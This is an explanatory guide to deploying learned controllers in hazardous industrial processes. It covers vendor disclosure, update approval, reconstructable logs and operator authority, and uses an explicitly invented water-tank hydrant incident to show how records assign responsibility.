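Before buying, the deployer should ask which conditions, and which combinations of conditions, the vendor tested the controller in. If the vendor says only that the tank's policy was trained on draws of up to five litres per second and at all hours, the deployer will not learn that the data contain no large draws at night. The deployer also needs to know which inputs the controller uses, what it does when one is missing, whether it still learns, and which failures the vendor has seen.

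Some vendors will refuse to disclose this, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The deployer can run the controller in shadow mode to establish its own, narrower envelope, limit the controller to giving advice, or buy something else. A deployer that puts an undocumented controller in charge of a hazardous process cannot use the vendor's refusal to disclose as a complete excuse.

#### Approving and announcing updates

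An update can introduce errors in situations where operators have learned to trust the controller, so the deployer needs to decide when a new version goes into service. A named person at the plant should review the new version's test results and approve it before the vendor's software installs it. Crews should hear about the change before their shift, and the old version should remain available.

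Nobody can approve each change to an adaptive controller, but the deployer can approve the limits within which it may change, save a copy every day, and return to an earlier copy if the current one fails the test cases. With this approach, the commercial cooling controller that retrained daily would have had one saved version for each day in use.

#### Keeping logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

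Engineers should be able to feed the recorded inputs into the recorded version of the controller and get the recorded command. They need the inputs as the controller received them, because the values on the screen may have different units or rounding. If the policy has a memory, they also need its internal state, and if it is stochastic, they need the random number it used. The systems' clocks must also agree. If the alarm system's clock is thirty seconds fast, the log may show an operator responding to an alarm before it sounded.

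Storage is no obstacle for the tank, since one 200-byte entry a minute takes up about 105 megabytes a year. Six months of logs may be too little to reveal slow faults, such as limescale that builds up over a year, so deployers have a reason to keep logs for longer than the AI Act requires.

#### Giving operators authority and time

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners stresses human oversight, but operators can oversee a controller only if they have the authority to stop it. A short written rule would help, such as "If the level and flow meters disagree, switch to the PI loop. You do not need permission." Managers then have to accept some unnecessary switches, because if they criticise every one, operators will learn to wait.

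Written authority to take over from the controller will not help operators if doing so takes longer than the process allows, so the deployer also has to check that they have enough time.

### One tank incident in its records

The following incident is invented. The tank's inlet can deliver 13 litres per second, and a pump supplying the production line stops automatically when the level falls to 1.00 m. The controller is version 7 of a frozen policy. At 14:00, the fire brigade opens a hydrant, which raises the draw from 3 to 12 litres per second.

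| Time | Level | Draw (L/s) | Proposed inflow (L/s) | Inflow after filter (L/s) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | 2.00 m | 12 | 6 | 6 | Hydrant opens |
| 14:01:40 | 1.70 m | 12 | 6 | 6 | Low-level alarm sounds |
| 14:02:00 | 1.64 m | 12 | 6 | 6 | Operator acknowledges the alarm and looks for a leak |
| 14:05:33 | 1.00 m | 12 | 6 | 6 | Production pump stops |
| 14:05:40 | 0.99 m | 9 | 6 | Bypassed; 13 by hand | Operator switches to manual and opens the valve fully |

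The full records support a different account from the one a hasty report might give, which is that the operator lost production by taking four minutes to respond to an alarm.

| Record | What it shows | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor installed version 7 two days earlier, without the plant's approval or a notice to the crews | Who changed the controller, and who allowed it? |
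| Inputs | The level and draw readings were correct | Did a bad sensor or poor maintenance mislead the controller? |
| Proposed action | The policy asked for 6 litres per second when 12 were leaving | Did the policy itself choose badly? |
| Filtered action | The filter passed the command unchanged | Did the filter fail, or did nobody give it a lower limit? |
| Alarms | The first alarm sounded after 100 seconds, and none reported an unfamiliar draw | When could the operator have known? |
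| Operator's response | The operator acknowledged the alarm in 20 seconds and took over in four minutes | Was the response reasonable in the time available? |

The inputs rule out a sensor fault, and the action the policy proposed was a bad one. To find out whether the update mattered, an engineer runs the old version, version 6, on the same inputs. It outputs an inflow of 11 litres per second. At that rate, the level would have fallen by only 3 cm a minute, and the pump would have kept running for another 33 minutes. The crews had seen version 6 cope with hydrant tests, so they had good reason to expect the same this time.

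The vendor has to explain why version 7 does worse and why it installed the update without approval. The deployer has to explain why its system accepted the update. The filter worked as configured, so the person who approved the list of limits has to explain why the list had no minimum level.

The deployer's drills had shown that an operator needs about four minutes to take over after an alarm. The pump stopped 3 minutes and 53 seconds after the alarm, so an operator who performed exactly as the deployer expected would still have been seven seconds late. If an alarm had sounded as soon as the draw went above five litres per second, the same operator would have taken over at 14:04, with the level at 1.28 m and the pump still running.

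If the vendor had claimed in its instructions that version 7 could handle draws of up to 15 litres per second, it would bear more of the responsibility. If the vendor had stated the true limit of five and the deployer had never told its crews, the deployer would bear more. An operator who had received the early alarm, knew the rule for switching to manual and did nothing for five minutes would have much more to explain.

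The logs do not show whether the operator was dealing with another alarm or was afraid to stop the controller, so someone has to ask. They record the operator's actions to the second, but not the meeting, perhaps two years earlier, at which engineers decided that the filter needed no lower limit. An investigator who reads only the logs will therefore mostly find things that the operator did. To correct this, the deployer should keep a record of who approved each limit, alarm and version, and why, in the same file as the logs.
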